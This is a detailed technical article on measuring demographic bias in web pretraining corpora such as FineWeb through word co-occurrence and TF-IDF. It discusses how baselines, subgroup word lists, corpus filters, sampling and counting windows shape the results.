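# Measuring demographic bias in web pretraining corpora with word co-occurrence and TF-IDF

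## What is measured, and why in the training text

A pretraining corpus is the text from which a language model first learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The largest corpora contain trillions of tokens, many of them from the web, so nobody can read them in full. To study how groups of people are described in such a corpus, researchers count words. They choose words that name a group, extract the text in which those words appear, and score the words found nearby. They then rank the scored words for each group and look for stereotypes that a model could learn in training.

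Some companies run their own web crawlers. Many other developers start from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has copied public web pages since 2007 and releases the copies for free as periodic snapshots. The August 2026 snapshot holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, according to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026).

Raw snapshots make poor training material because they are full of menus, gibberish and copies of the same page. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, turned 96 snapshots into the corpus FineWeb. The team extracted the main text from each page, dropped blocklisted adult sites, and kept pages that a language classifier scored at 0.65 or more for English. It then removed near-duplicates within each snapshot and discarded pages that failed simple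 quality rules, such as those where very few lines end in punctuation. This left about 15 trillion tokens at publication, and later snapshots have brought the total above 18.5 trillion, according to the dataset card, Hugging Face's *FineWeb*. To make the educational subset, FineWeb-Edu, the team had Meta's model Llama-3-70B-Instruct score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their value in school teaching. It then trained a small classifier to imitate the scores, ran it over all of FineWeb, and kept the pages rated 3 or higher, which came to 1.3 trillion tokens.

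Filters like these affect how groups appear in a corpus. For the main corpus, Hugging Face avoided toxicity classifiers and filters that compare a page with a "gold" source such as Wikipedia, on the grounds that such tools remove too much text in some dialects and too readily flag text about some groups as toxic. FineWeb-Edu, however, was made with a learned quality filter. Penedo and colleagues found that this filter keeps proportionally more pages on education, history and politics, and fewer on business, entertainment and travel. The words around "woman" can therefore differ between the two corpora, even though FineWeb-Edu is a subset of the main corpus.

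### Co-occurrence and two kinds of skew

In the sentence "The young woman phoned a plumber because the kitchen was flooding," "woman" is a subgroup term, a word that stands for a demographic group. "Plumber", "kitchen" and "flooding" are context words, the words to be scored. Each co-occurs with "woman" once because it falls in the same counting window, the stretch of text within which two words count as appearing together. The window here is a sentence, but it could also be a fixed number of words or, as in the FineWeb analysis, a whole document, which is usually the text of one web page. If "young" is a subgroup term for age, the sentence also enters a second count. Co-occurrence counts don't record that the woman is the customer and that the plumber could be anyone.

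Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 documents containing "man", 500,000 containing "woman", and none containing both. This difference in how often groups are mentioned is a representation skew. Suppose also that "plumber" appears in 900 of the "man" documents (0.09%) and 100 of the "woman" documents (0.02%). The difference between these rates is an association skew, a difference in which words appear alongside the terms for different groups. The raw counts differ by a factor of 9, which is the product of a factor of 2 from representation and a factor of 4.5 from association. If "plumber" had appeared in 450 "woman" documents, the rates would have been equal and only the representation skew would remain.

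Representation bias and implicit stereotypes both occur in practice, and they call for different measurements. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) treat simple group frequencies as a measure of what they call representation bias, and co-occurrence patterns as a measure of implicit stereotypes. In FineWeb, "man" is much more common than "woman", but that alone doesn't show whether the two words appear alongside different words.

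Both skews concern text about a group, not text written by its members. Penedo and colleagues also tested models trained on their corpora on tweets divided into African-American and white English, measuring perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. The FineWeb model's perplexity was 247 on the African-American tweets and 99 on the white ones, and the FineWeb-Edu model's was 575 and 192. Counting the words around a subgroup term would not reveal such a gap.

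### Bias relative to what

Calling a measured skew a bias requires a judgment about what the number should have been. The standard could be equal treatment of the groups, or the state of the world outside the text, such as employment statistics. A researcher can also take the rest of the corpus as the norm and ask whether a word is more tied to a group than the group's overall frequency would predict. Or the researcher can judge the association mainly by whether it harms anyone.

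The invented corpus above has 1,000 documents with "plumber", of which 100 contain "woman". Suppose further that women hold 3% of plumbing jobs.

| Baseline | Expected "woman" documents out of 1,000 | Verdict on the actual 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers for both groups | 500 | Far too few women |
| Rest of the corpus, where "woman" has a third of the documents | 333 | Too few women, by a smaller margin |
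| The workforce | 30 | More than three times too many women |
| Harm | None | Depends on what the documents say |

Equal treatment is ambiguous even in this small example. A researcher who wants "plumber" to appear in the same share of each group's documents, rather than the same number, would get 333 instead of 500. On the harm baseline, a hundred pages about women who run plumbing firms would produce the same count as a hundred pages of jokes about women who try to.

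Published work shows the same dependence. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, judged the model against parity. The paper tested GPT-3 with openings such as "The detective was a" and compared the probability that a male word would come next with that of a female one. Of 388 occupations, 83% leaned male. The average logarithm of the female-to-male ratio was −1.11, where zero would be parity; if the logarithm is natural, a male word was typically about three times as likely. But a model that had only learned that "man" is a more common word than "woman" would also score below zero, so part of that figure may reflect representation rather than associations with occupations. *Bias Out-of-the-Box* (2021) instead compared OpenAI's earlier model GPT-2 with the US workforce. GPT-2 generated few women plumbers or truck drivers, which looks biased if the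 standard is parity, but the jobs it assigned were less segregated by gender than real ones.

None of these baselines is safe to adopt by default. Under parity, the association between "woman" and "pregnancy" counts as bias. Workforce figures vary by country and year, and matching an unfair labour market does not make a text fair. Using the rest of the corpus as the norm ignores the corpus's own representation skew. In the FineWeb analysis, Penedo and colleagues use a form of equal treatment. They compare a context word's score for one term with its average across all terms in the same category, so a resulting score of zero means that the term is at the average. The comparison uses no real-world data from outside the corpus.

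Many authors who study bias do not explain what harm it does. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language systems. They found that 16% gave vague reasons for the work or none, while 32% had no apparent normative concern and often focused on system performance instead. They argue that analysing bias already involves judging some behaviour good and some harmful, so authors should state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. They separate allocational harms, where a system distributes things like jobs or credit unfairly, from representational harms, where it demeans a group, stereotypes it or leaves it out. Thirty of the papers named allocational harms as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them.

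The survey covered systems and excluded work that uses language technology to measure social bias in text, but its standard also applies to that work. A co-occurrence count can at most bear on representational harm, since a corpus does not make decisions such as whom to hire. The FineWeb analysis partly meets the standard. Penedo and colleagues chose groups with a history of discrimination and named stereotyping as the concern, but their procedure does not separate harmful associations from harmless ones, so whoever reads the lists has to make that judgement.

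### Why count in the text

The main practical reason to measure bias in the training text, rather than in the outputs that affect people, is that developers have the corpus before they have the model. At that stage they can still drop a source, change the mix or rewrite passages. Outputs are also harder to interpret because they depend on the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* acknowledges this problem in its own tests on race, where the prompts named a race and so pushed GPT-3 to talk about race in a way that ordinary use might not.

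Developers can also train many models on one corpus. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, gave this as their reason for documenting the biases of their data "and not a specific model". They wanted to let users decide which parts of the corpus to train on. There is also a legal reason, at least in Europe. Görge and colleagues read the AI Act as requiring developers to identify and mitigate biases against protected groups in their data.

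All this assumes that what is in the text ends up in the model, and there is evidence that it does. *How far can bias go?* (2024) compared the open corpus Dolma with OLMo 7B, a model trained on it, and found that the proportions of women and men across occupations in the output of the base model (the model after pretraining alone) strongly followed those in the corpus. There is also reason to be cautious about repairing the text. Görge and colleagues removed stereotypes and imbalances from a dataset, fine-tuned several models on it, and saw no consistent improvement on bias benchmarks. Those models had already learned from other text, though, so we cannot infer from this result what pretraining on a cleaned corpus would do.

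The method also requires access to the corpus, so outsiders can apply it only to published ones. Penedo and colleagues point out that the developers of Llama 3 and Mixtral released the models but not the pretraining data.

### From GPT-3 to FineWeb

For large language models, the practice began with text the models generated. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-3 prompts such as "She was very" and "Christians are", generated 800 short samples for each prompt, and counted the words that appeared in them.

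Around the turn of 2021, Gao and colleagues applied the co-occurrence count to the training data itself. They wrote that GPT-3's makers had discussed the ethics of the model but not of its dataset, and that nobody who built a corpus for very large language models had yet documented it seriously. In their own corpus, the Pile, which holds 825 GiB of text from 22 sources, they counted which words appeared in the same sentence as "he" or "she", the names of religious groups, and phrases like "black man". They scored the differences with their own formula. They preferred to document troubling material rather than remove it, because what counts as suitable training text depends on what the model is for.

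FineWeb (Penedo et al., 2024) used nouns and adjectives instead of pronouns, left out race and added age, and widened the window from the sentence to the document. It scored words with TF-IDF, a measure from information retrieval that favours words that are frequent in a document but occur in few documents overall. The analysis used random samples of about 10 billion tokens from FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, with eleven subgroup terms in three categories (gender, religion and age). Once the terms are chosen, the procedure has five steps.

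1. Build a vocabulary of all the words that occur at least twice in the dataset.
2. For each subgroup term, pull out every document that contains it.
3. Give each vocabulary word found in those documents a TF-IDF score for that term.
4. From that score, subtract the word's average score across all the terms in the category. (The paper words this step more loosely, but the published numbers fit this reading.)
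5. Keep the words that come out above zero, which in the published tables means above the category's average, and list them with the most skewed at the top.

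## Choosing the words that stand for a group

The five-step FineWeb analysis starts from a finished list of subgroup terms. That list determines which documents are analyzed, and no later step can correct for a badly chosen term.

Penedo and colleagues used eleven terms: "old" and "young" for age; "man", "woman" and "non-binary" for gender; and "muslim", "christian", "jewish", "hindu", "buddhist" and "atheist" for religion. They converted the terms to lowercase and included only groups that English-speaking countries recognise as sensitive or protected. Before scoring any context words, they charted how often each term occurs in their two samples. "Man" occurs far more often than "woman" or "non-binary", and "christian" far more often than any other religion term. They describe this as a relative overrepresentation of words that reflect dominant norms. However, Christians are the largest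 religious group in most English-speaking countries, so relative to the population, "christian" is probably less overrepresented than "man".

With one word per group, a reader can check the whole list at a glance. However, the analysis then learns about women only from documents that contain the exact word "woman". It leaves out a page about somebody's grandmother if the page only calls her "she" or "Grandma".

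### Where other lists come from

Many researchers inherit their words. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier bias research, six borrowed from psychology and other social sciences, and seven extracted words from the corpus under study. Only five relied on the authors' own selection. (Some papers did several of these things.)

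Pronouns are the simplest choice for gender because they are very common and in English rarely mean anything else, but they can't be used to identify religion or age. *How far can bias go?* combined them with nouns. Its male list has 15 words, from "he" and "his" to "grandson" and "uncle", and the study compared this list and a female one with 220 occupations. It kept only occupations that could be matched to US labour statistics. It also replaced words like "spokesman" with neutral forms, because a gendered job title would produce the association by itself, but "headmaster" and "postmaster" are still on the list.

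*I'm sorry to hear that* (Smith, Hall and colleagues, 2022) introduces a much longer list, HolisticBias, which has nearly 600 descriptors on 13 demographic axes, such as ability, race and gender. Smith and colleagues compiled it with experts and people with lived experience of the terms. They used it to test models by putting a descriptor and a noun into sentences like "I am a disabled parent." Meta's researchers then used the same descriptors to count mentions of groups in Llama 2's pretraining corpus (*Llama 2*, 2023). About 8% of documents contained a religion descriptor, and of those, 33% contained "christian", 15% "catholic" and 13% "jewish". Among the documents with a nationality descriptor, 69% contained "american".

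A word list written for prompts may not work for counting words in web pages. In "I am a straight parent," the word "straight" almost certainly means heterosexual, but on a web page it may describe a road. Meta's researchers therefore removed "straight", "white" and "black" from the rankings they published. The five most common remaining terms for sexual orientation all referred to LGBTQ+ people, led by "gay", which appeared in 15% of the documents on that axis. The five percentages add up to about 30%, so at least two thirds of those documents contain none of the five terms. This is probably because the researchers removed "straight" from the ranking but still counted the documents containing it in the total.

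Wikidata, a public database of structured facts linked to Wikipedia, is another source of terms. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) drew on it in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* to audit how automated filters treat mentions of different groups in Common Crawl. They matched words for gender identities and nationalities in 102,727 English documents, then dropped ambiguous and rare mentions. This left 47,031 sentences for the lexicon of transgender and cisgender people, 70,925 for the five-category gender lexicon, and only 9,975 for the lexicon of geographical origin, spread over 17 world regions. Seven of the regions had fewer than 50 sentences each, which the team considered too few for statistical tests.

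### Frequencies under different lists

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, January 2026) reports how often group terms appear in two smaller corpora. One is used to train BabyLMs, small models that learn from about 100 million words, including transcribed speech to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia. The other is the authors' reconstruction of the corpus used to train BERT, an older and widely used language model, and has about 3 billion tokens from Wikipedia and books. The authors used a list of keywords for each group and calculated what share of each corpus those keywords make up.

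| Keywords for | BabyLM corpus | BERT corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 2.07% | 1.83% |
| Female | 1.03% | 1.30% |
| Black | 0.035% | 0.062% |
| Caucasian | 0.049% | 0.067% |
| Asian | 0.014% | 0.034% |
| Christian | 0.034% | 0.065% |
| Jewish | 0.008% | 0.007% |
| Muslim | 0.007% | 0.028% |
| LGBTQ+ | 0.017% | 0.022% |

Male words are more common than female words in both corpora, by a factor of 2 in one and 1.4 in the other. Christian terms also lead, as they do in FineWeb, outnumbering Muslim terms by about five to one in the BabyLM corpus and by little more than two to one in the BERT corpus. At a frequency of 0.007%, Muslim terms occur only about 7,000 times in 100 million words, which is not much material for studying the words around them.

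Changing the list can even reverse a result. In the Llama 2 corpus, 51% of the documents with any gender pronoun (including "they") contain a "he" pronoun and 28% a "she" pronoun. But among the documents with a gender or sex descriptor, 50% contain "female" and 39% contain "male". *ROBBIE* (2023), which also counted HolisticBias descriptors, found the same order in Common Crawl, where "female" appears in 3.5% of documents and "male" in 2.7%. The paper suggests that writers use "female" to mark a departure from a male default. People write "female pilot" when they would just write "pilot" for a man. If that is right, a high count for "female" reflects the same norm as a high count for "he", and looking only at the adjectives would make the corpus seem to favour women.

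### What a term catches by mistake

"Old" is probably the weakest of FineWeb's eleven terms, because it can also describe houses, jokes and friends, or even a child, as in "she is ten years old". The published associations fit this suspicion. After "old" itself, the words most skewed towards it are "just", "new" and "like". These don't seem to be about people, unlike the top words for "young", which are "children", "women" and "school".

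Religion terms have similar problems. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a photographer whose first name is Christian. Its other examples from Common Crawl mention poor reviews, female fireflies and vegan nail colour. Lowercasing the text makes some of these problems worse, because it merges "Polish" with "polish" and removes the capital letter that many publications now use in "Black" when it refers to people.

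Such errors matter more because they affect some groups more than others. Unlike "buddhist", "christian" is a common first name, so part of its lead over the other religion terms must come from people's names, though it's impossible to tell how much from the published charts.

### What a term misses

**Plurals and variants.** FineWeb's list has "woman" but not "women", so documents that contain only the plural are not counted for "woman". "Women" appears instead as a context word and, as expected, scores higher for "woman" than for "man". The omission could particularly affect measurements of stereotypes, because generalisations about a group tend to be in the plural ("women are", "Muslims believe"). Spelling differences also cause lists to miss documents. Penedo and colleagues searched for "non-binary", while Udagawa and colleagues list "nonbinary". FineWeb's religion terms also differ in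 word class, since "christian" and "muslim" can be nouns or adjectives, but "jewish" is only an adjective, and the list does not include "jew".

Writers treat some groups as the default, so few texts point out that someone is white, straight or not disabled. Those that do usually have a reason, so documents that name a default group don't represent documents about its members in general. When Udagawa and colleagues ranked the words in Common Crawl most closely associated with "white" compared with other race and ethnicity terms, "supremacist", "privileged" and "settlers" were near the top. Most text about white people doesn't contain the word "white", and most of it has nothing to do with these subjects.

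Rare terms can have a similar effect. In FineWeb, the words most associated with "non-binary" include "gender", "trans" and "queer", so many of the documents that use it are probably discussions of gender identity. "Man" often just refers in passing to somebody in a story. Comparing the two terms therefore partly means comparing two kinds of text.

**Names and indirect references.** A text can show that a person is a Muslim woman through her name, a pronoun, a mention of her husband or a description of her prayers, without using any term on the list. In the Llama 2 corpus, at least a fifth of documents contain a "she" pronoun, but only about 3% contain "female". Stranisci and colleagues recovered some indirect references by using a program to find people's names, then looking those people up in Wikidata for their gender and country of birth. This works only for people well known enough to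 have an entry, and country of birth is a rough guide to ethnicity.

Some words for a group occur mostly in hostile text, and others mostly in text by its own members. FineWeb's list contains no slurs, so it misses any page that insults a group without also using the neutral word. Adding slurs would find some of those pages, but also pages by queer writers who use reclaimed slurs for themselves. Anyone compiling a longer list has to decide whether to include such terms. HolisticBias includes "Oriental", and *ROBBIE* cautions that members of the groups concerned do not prefer all of HolisticBias's terms. A count for "Oriental" may reflect who still uses the word more than how the web describes Asian people.

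**Other languages.** *Multilingual Holistic Bias* (2023) points out that the original HolisticBias cannot be used to study bias across languages, and it uses human translations of selected full sentences instead of swapping single words. Word-for-word translation would cause grammatical problems. A Spanish adjective usually has a masculine and a feminine form, so a religion term can also carry gender, while Finnish and Turkish have no separate words for "he" and "she". The categories also change. FineWeb's categories come from characteristics that English-speaking countries protect, and a list for Indian text that left out caste would miss one of the main grounds of discrimination there.

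### How far the choice of words changes a result

In the FineWeb method, adding or removing a subgroup term affects the results for the other terms in its category, because it changes the average they are all compared with. The word "sex" has a TF-IDF score of 0.019 for "non-binary", 0.012 for "woman" and 0.007 for "man". The average is about 0.013, slightly above the score for "woman", so "sex" is not on the list of words associated with "woman". If Penedo and colleagues had used only "man" and "woman", the average would have been 0.0095 and "sex" would have been on the list, with no change to the documents about women.

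Antoniak and Mimno tested how the choice of words affects measurements of bias in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts have similar numbers. In one case, they imagined a scholar who wants to know whether book reviews portray women more negatively in some genres than in others. They trained embeddings on Goodreads reviews of romance novels and on reviews of history and biography. Then they measured how close words for women were to a set of unpleasant words, using six female word lists from published papers. One list began with "woman", "women" and "she", another with "lady", "nun" and "heroine", and a third with "baker", "counselor" and "nanny".

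All six lists gave similar results for the romance reviews. For history and biography, the scholar would have found a large difference between the genres with some lists and no significant difference with others.

They also measured how well pairs of opposing lists could be told apart, from 0 (mixed together) to 1 (fully separated). Female and male lists of family words, such as "sister" and "brother", scored 0.91. Another pair meant to represent gender, with "countrywoman", "sororal" and "witches" against "countryman", "fraternal" and "wizards", scored only 0.38. Lists of Black and white surnames, which both included "Harris" and "Robinson", scored 0.05.

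These tests used embeddings and fairly small corpora, so their numbers do not apply to TF-IDF scores on billions of tokens. A larger corpus would reduce random variation, but "nanny" and "woman" would still mean different things. Antoniak and Mimno found similar variation between lists in embeddings trained on a large collection of Google News articles.

### Remedies and their costs

Adding "women", "nonbinary" and "jew" to FineWeb's terms would take minutes and fix some clear gaps, but a longer list is also more likely to count words used in an unrelated sense. In the counts published in *ROBBIE*, "stud" is one of the ten most frequent HolisticBias descriptors for gender and sex, but it can also mean a horse, an earring or a piece of timber. Analysts also have to decide which words belong together. Meta's researchers had to remove duplicates because HolisticBias lists some terms under both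 gender and sexual orientation. And if an analyst pools 50 words into one group, a skew in the result may come from two or three of them.

Sense filtering deals with the wrong meanings. Udagawa and colleagues began with 97 keywords in ten classes, such as disability, religion and nationality, and wrote a short definition for each, for example "a person of asian race/ethnicity". Ordinary dictionary senses were of no use, because dictionaries do not separate Asian visitors from Asian cuisine. For each keyword they took 1,000 sentences from Common Crawl and had a large language model, Mixtral-8x22B, judge whether the keyword referred to a person of that kind. They then trained a much smaller model on these judgements, so that they could run it on millions of sentences. (A further classifier rated whether each sentence spoke well or badly of the person.)

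The small model agreed only moderately with the large one, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was not much higher on the few keywords that people also labelled, ranging from 0.56 to 0.70 among the annotators and between them and the models. Some sentences are ambiguous for anyone. The filter also let some errors through. For example, "collar" was among the words most tied to "white", presumably from "white-collar". The filter would not help with "old" as it stands, because its keywords do not cover age.

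Running a trained detector probably takes little computing power. Penedo and colleagues used 6,000 GPU hours to run their educational classifier, also a small model, over all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb. At that rate, a sample of 10 billion tokens would take about four GPU hours. The harder problem is that a trained detector can recognise one group better than another, which would create a skew that is not in the text. Ruling this out requires hand-labelled examples for every group on the list.

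Sense filters also can't find people whom no keyword names, because they only discard keyword matches. To find those people, a researcher needs something like the name lookup in the Wikidata audit, which is more likely to find famous people. Even that will miss most of the people whose group a text doesn't mention because it is treated as the default.

Antoniak and Mimno recommend an approach that takes less work, which is to publish the full list with the reasons for each word, read through it for problems, and repeat the measurement with alternative words. FineWeb at least publishes its eleven terms. Antoniak and Mimno could not find the complete list for one of the 18 papers they surveyed.

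## Extracting the text and deciding what counts as together

Once the subgroup terms are fixed, the analyst extracts the documents that contain them. By then the makers of the corpus have discarded most of the web. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a corpus whose filtering setup FineWeb partly copied. RefinedWeb's language filter removed about half of the documents, its quality rules 24% of the remainder, and its deduplication another 12%. These removals matter here because several studies have found that such steps remove text about different groups at different rates.

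### What filters remove before the count

C4, a corpus made from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, excludes every document that contained a word from a public list of obscene words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined the corpus and published a version without the blocklist so that others could compare the two. According to Stranisci and colleagues' summary of the findings, such blocklists also remove non-pornographic text by queer people and sex educators, along with harmless mentions of identity terms.

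C4's list of blocked words contains "sex", so the standard version of C4 should have no page with that word, whether it is pornography, sex education or advice on filling in a passport form. The association between "sex" and "non-binary" found in FineWeb therefore could not appear in C4. Penedo and colleagues adopted several of C4's other rules but do not name the word list among them, and they blocked adult sites by web address instead. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) also blocked hosts where more than a tiny share of pages named a dating site, and accepted the loss of many harmless websites. Such a rule would probably have changed FineWeb's results for religion, which dating sites strongly affected.

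In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets. They found eight kinds of strategy for keeping out harmful text, and a trend towards describing these strategies less. They then compared seven filters by running them on five samples from Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 English documents. They identified people by looking up names, as in the Wikidata audit. The table below shows the share of each group's mentions that five of the filters removed. "Post-colonial" roughly means people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

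| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

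As Stranisci and Hardmeier stress, the filters aimed at harm remove mentions of women more often than mentions of men. But the quality filters in the last two rows remove far more text, and they remove mentions of men more often. By the paper's counts, women made up 21.5% of the mentions before filtering. C4's word list lowers this to about 21.2%, while the Reddit-based filter raises it to 24.7%. The harm filters probably affect associations more, because the text they remove is less varied. Among the Western women whose mentions they flagged, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the top occupations before filtering.

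That audit, published by Stranisci and colleagues in June 2026, tested four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are models that screen prompts and answers once an AI system is in use. C4's word list flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mention transgender people and 48.5% of those that mention cisgender people. For women and men, the figures were 61.4% and 47.3%. Dolma's classifier showed almost no difference in either comparison, and the slur list flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones. The guardrails showed disparities in the same direction as the word list. Llama-Guard, for example, flagged 30.1% of the sentences about women and 19.4% of those about men. Guardrails do not change the corpus, so they do not affect co-occurrence counts.

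The paper describes these percentages as rates among sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, not as shares of all mentions on the web. That description is doubtful, because the four rates for cisgender people add up to only 77%. If every sentence had been flagged, they would add up to at least 100%. The gaps for C4's list do run in the same direction as those in the earlier test on named people. Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. They might have kept fewer in a random sample, because this one deliberately included many cases where the systems disagreed.

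Filters that don't target harmful content can also favour some people's pages. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and used that page to infer the owner's interests, social role and location. They then ran ten quality and language filters on one random page from each site. The rules written for DeepMind's model Gopher, which FineWeb also applies, removed 42% of the pages from jewellery designers but only 16% of those from self-described atheists. In another test, they kept only the 10% of pages that fastText, FineWeb's language classifier, scored as most clearly English. This retained 32% of the pages from self-described Christians, a higher share than for any other role.

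FineWeb's cutoff for English is much less strict than that, so the advantage for Christian sites is probably smaller there. The study also covers text written by a group rather than text about it, and it leaves out race and gender because few "about" pages state them. Its results on location may matter more for religion terms. CLD2, another language classifier, removed pages linked to Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages linked to Northern Europe. Some of the pages mixed languages, and in others the names of people, products and places caused classifier errors. A filter like this could remove documents containing "buddhist" more often than documents containing "christian".

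Small differences in filtering can make web corpora measurably different. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Bias of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Bias Propagation Through Training*, trained a classifier to identify whether a text came from C4, FineWeb or RefinedWeb. It was right 74.8% of the time, against 33.3% for random guessing. Much of the signal came from formatting, but word frequencies alone distinguished C4 from FineWeb 63% of the time, against 50% for random guessing. A list of associations from one of these corpora therefore can't represent the web in general.

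### Sampling and rare terms

Penedo and colleagues analysed samples of 10 billion tokens each, about 1/1,500 of FineWeb and 1/130 of FineWeb-Edu. Mansour and Heckel measured an average of 621 tokens per FineWeb text, so the FineWeb sample should contain around 16 million documents.

That is plenty for "man", but it may not be for a rare term like "non-binary". Suppose a term appears in one in 20,000 documents, which gives 800 documents in the sample, and a context word appears in 1% of them. We would expect 8 documents with both words, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 3 to 13. For a term in 5% of all documents, we would expect 8,000, and chance would rarely change that by more than about 2%. A single website with 80 pages could also supply a tenth of the rare term's documents, and the subjects it covers most would then look like associations with the group.

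The full corpus would have about 1.2 million documents containing the same rare term. An analyst could therefore extract all the documents for rare terms and only a sample for common ones, as long as the frequency comparison comes from a random sample of the whole corpus.

*How far can bias go?* instead took at most 100,000 documents per occupation from Dolma. This reduces processing for common occupations and keeps every document for rare ones. If the selection is random, the ratio of female to male words within an occupation should stay about the same, but the relative frequency of occupations won't. If "teacher" had 5 million documents and "postmaster" 50,000, teachers would look only twice as common in the capped sample, rather than 100 times. Rare group terms also stay rare in the sample. In 100,000 documents about nurses, "non-binary" might appear a handful of times.

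### Searching the whole corpus

Finding every document with a rare term in a corpus of several terabytes used to be impractical for most researchers. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) introduced WIMBD, a toolkit that makes this manageable. One part tallies corpus statistics such as document lengths, duplicates, toxic language and how often demographic terms occur together with sentiment. The other uses the search engine Elasticsearch to find documents that contain a given word or phrase. The team ran its experiments on one machine with 224 processors and 882 GB of memory, plus a cluster for the search index.

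A search index stores, for each word, which documents contain it and where. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, indexed about 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German text from FineWeb-2, a multilingual relative of FineWeb. In a trial run on a single 363 GB FineWeb snapshot, indexing took almost nine hours and produced a 604 GB index, larger than the text itself. An ordinary word search in the German index took only 0.19 seconds on average, but searches that allow for typing errors took 3.5 seconds.

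Altemir Marinas and colleagues used their index to search for slurs and misinformation, not for associations with groups. Anyone using such an index to measure co-occurrence first has to check how it processes words. By default, theirs converts text to lowercase, removes accents and very common words, and reduces words to a stem, so that a search for "climate" also finds "climatic". A typical English stemmer would merge "muslims" with "muslim", which is useful, but it would also merge "christianity" with "christian". It would not merge "women" with "woman", because the plural is irregular. The index also keeps an unstemmed version of the text for exact searches, which is safer for measuring co-occurrence with subgroup terms.

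The order of the results can also skew the sample. The engine ranks documents by relevance, and its formula favours short documents that repeat the search term. The first 100,000 hits for "hindu" will therefore be mostly pages about Hindus, with few that mention a Hindu neighbour in passing.

### Which words count as context

FineWeb's minimum of two occurrences removes little from the vocabulary besides one-off typing errors. *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function* (2019) measured associations in model-generated text and included only words that occurred more than 20 times with gendered words.

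The right minimum count depends on the score. If a word occurs only twice near gendered words, and male and female are equally likely each time, there is a 50% chance that both gendered words are the same gender. The word would then appear entirely male or entirely female under a score based on the ratio of the two. With 21 occurrences, the chance that all are the same gender is about one in a million. A score averaged over all of a group's documents is less sensitive to low counts, since a word found in two documents out of thousands will score near zero.

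**Stop words** are very common words, such as "the" and "of", that many analyses delete because they reveal little about a text's subject. Deleting them is not one of the five published steps, but FineWeb's tables contain neither "the" nor "and", so Penedo and colleagues presumably did so. Standard lists also include "he", "she", "his" and "her". None of these appears among the top words for "man", even though pages about a man usually contain "he" many times. We therefore can't tell from the tables whether pages that contain "woman" are mostly about women.

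Lowercasing turns "US" into "us", which is on many stop-word lists, so the United States can disappear from the results.

**Apostrophes and hyphens.** FineWeb's tables include the words "don" and "ve", which are almost certainly left over from "don't" and "I've". Many simple programs split text at apostrophes and discard single letters, so "don't" becomes "don". "Don" has a TF-IDF score of 0.021 for "atheist" and 0.004 for "hindu". The difference more likely comes from informal argument on pages with the word "atheist", where people often write "don't", than from mentions of men called Don. Such programs normally split text at hyphens too, but "non-binary" stays whole in the tables, so it probably received special treatment. If other hyphenated words did not, "anti-muslim" became "anti" and "muslim", and a page whose only mention of Muslims was "anti-muslim" would count as a page about Muslims.

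### How close is close enough

The counting window is the whole document for FineWeb and the sentence for the Pile. *How far can bias go?* also used the sentence for Dolma. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024), which introduces the UnStereoEval test, removes stop words from the Pile and then moves a ten-word window over it to find which words co-occur with "she" and which with "he". *Seeds of Stereotypes* (Hansen, Andersen and colleagues, 2024) looked for words for race and gender around the names of 18 diseases. Its main results use a 100-word window, with 50 words on either side of the disease name.

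Suppose a 600-word page from a local newspaper, somewhat longer than the average FineWeb text, uses "woman" once, in this passage: "Judges tasted forty loaves. The woman who owns the bakery on Mill Road won a prize for the bread that she and her brothers bake each night in an old brick oven." The next sentence contains "loan", 40 words after "woman". A list of other headlines at the foot of the page, another 400 words later, includes "robbery".

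| Pair | Whole document | Sentence | Ten words, without stop words | 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| woman, bakery | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| woman, loaves | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| woman, oven | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| woman, loan | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| woman, robbery | Yes | No | No | No |

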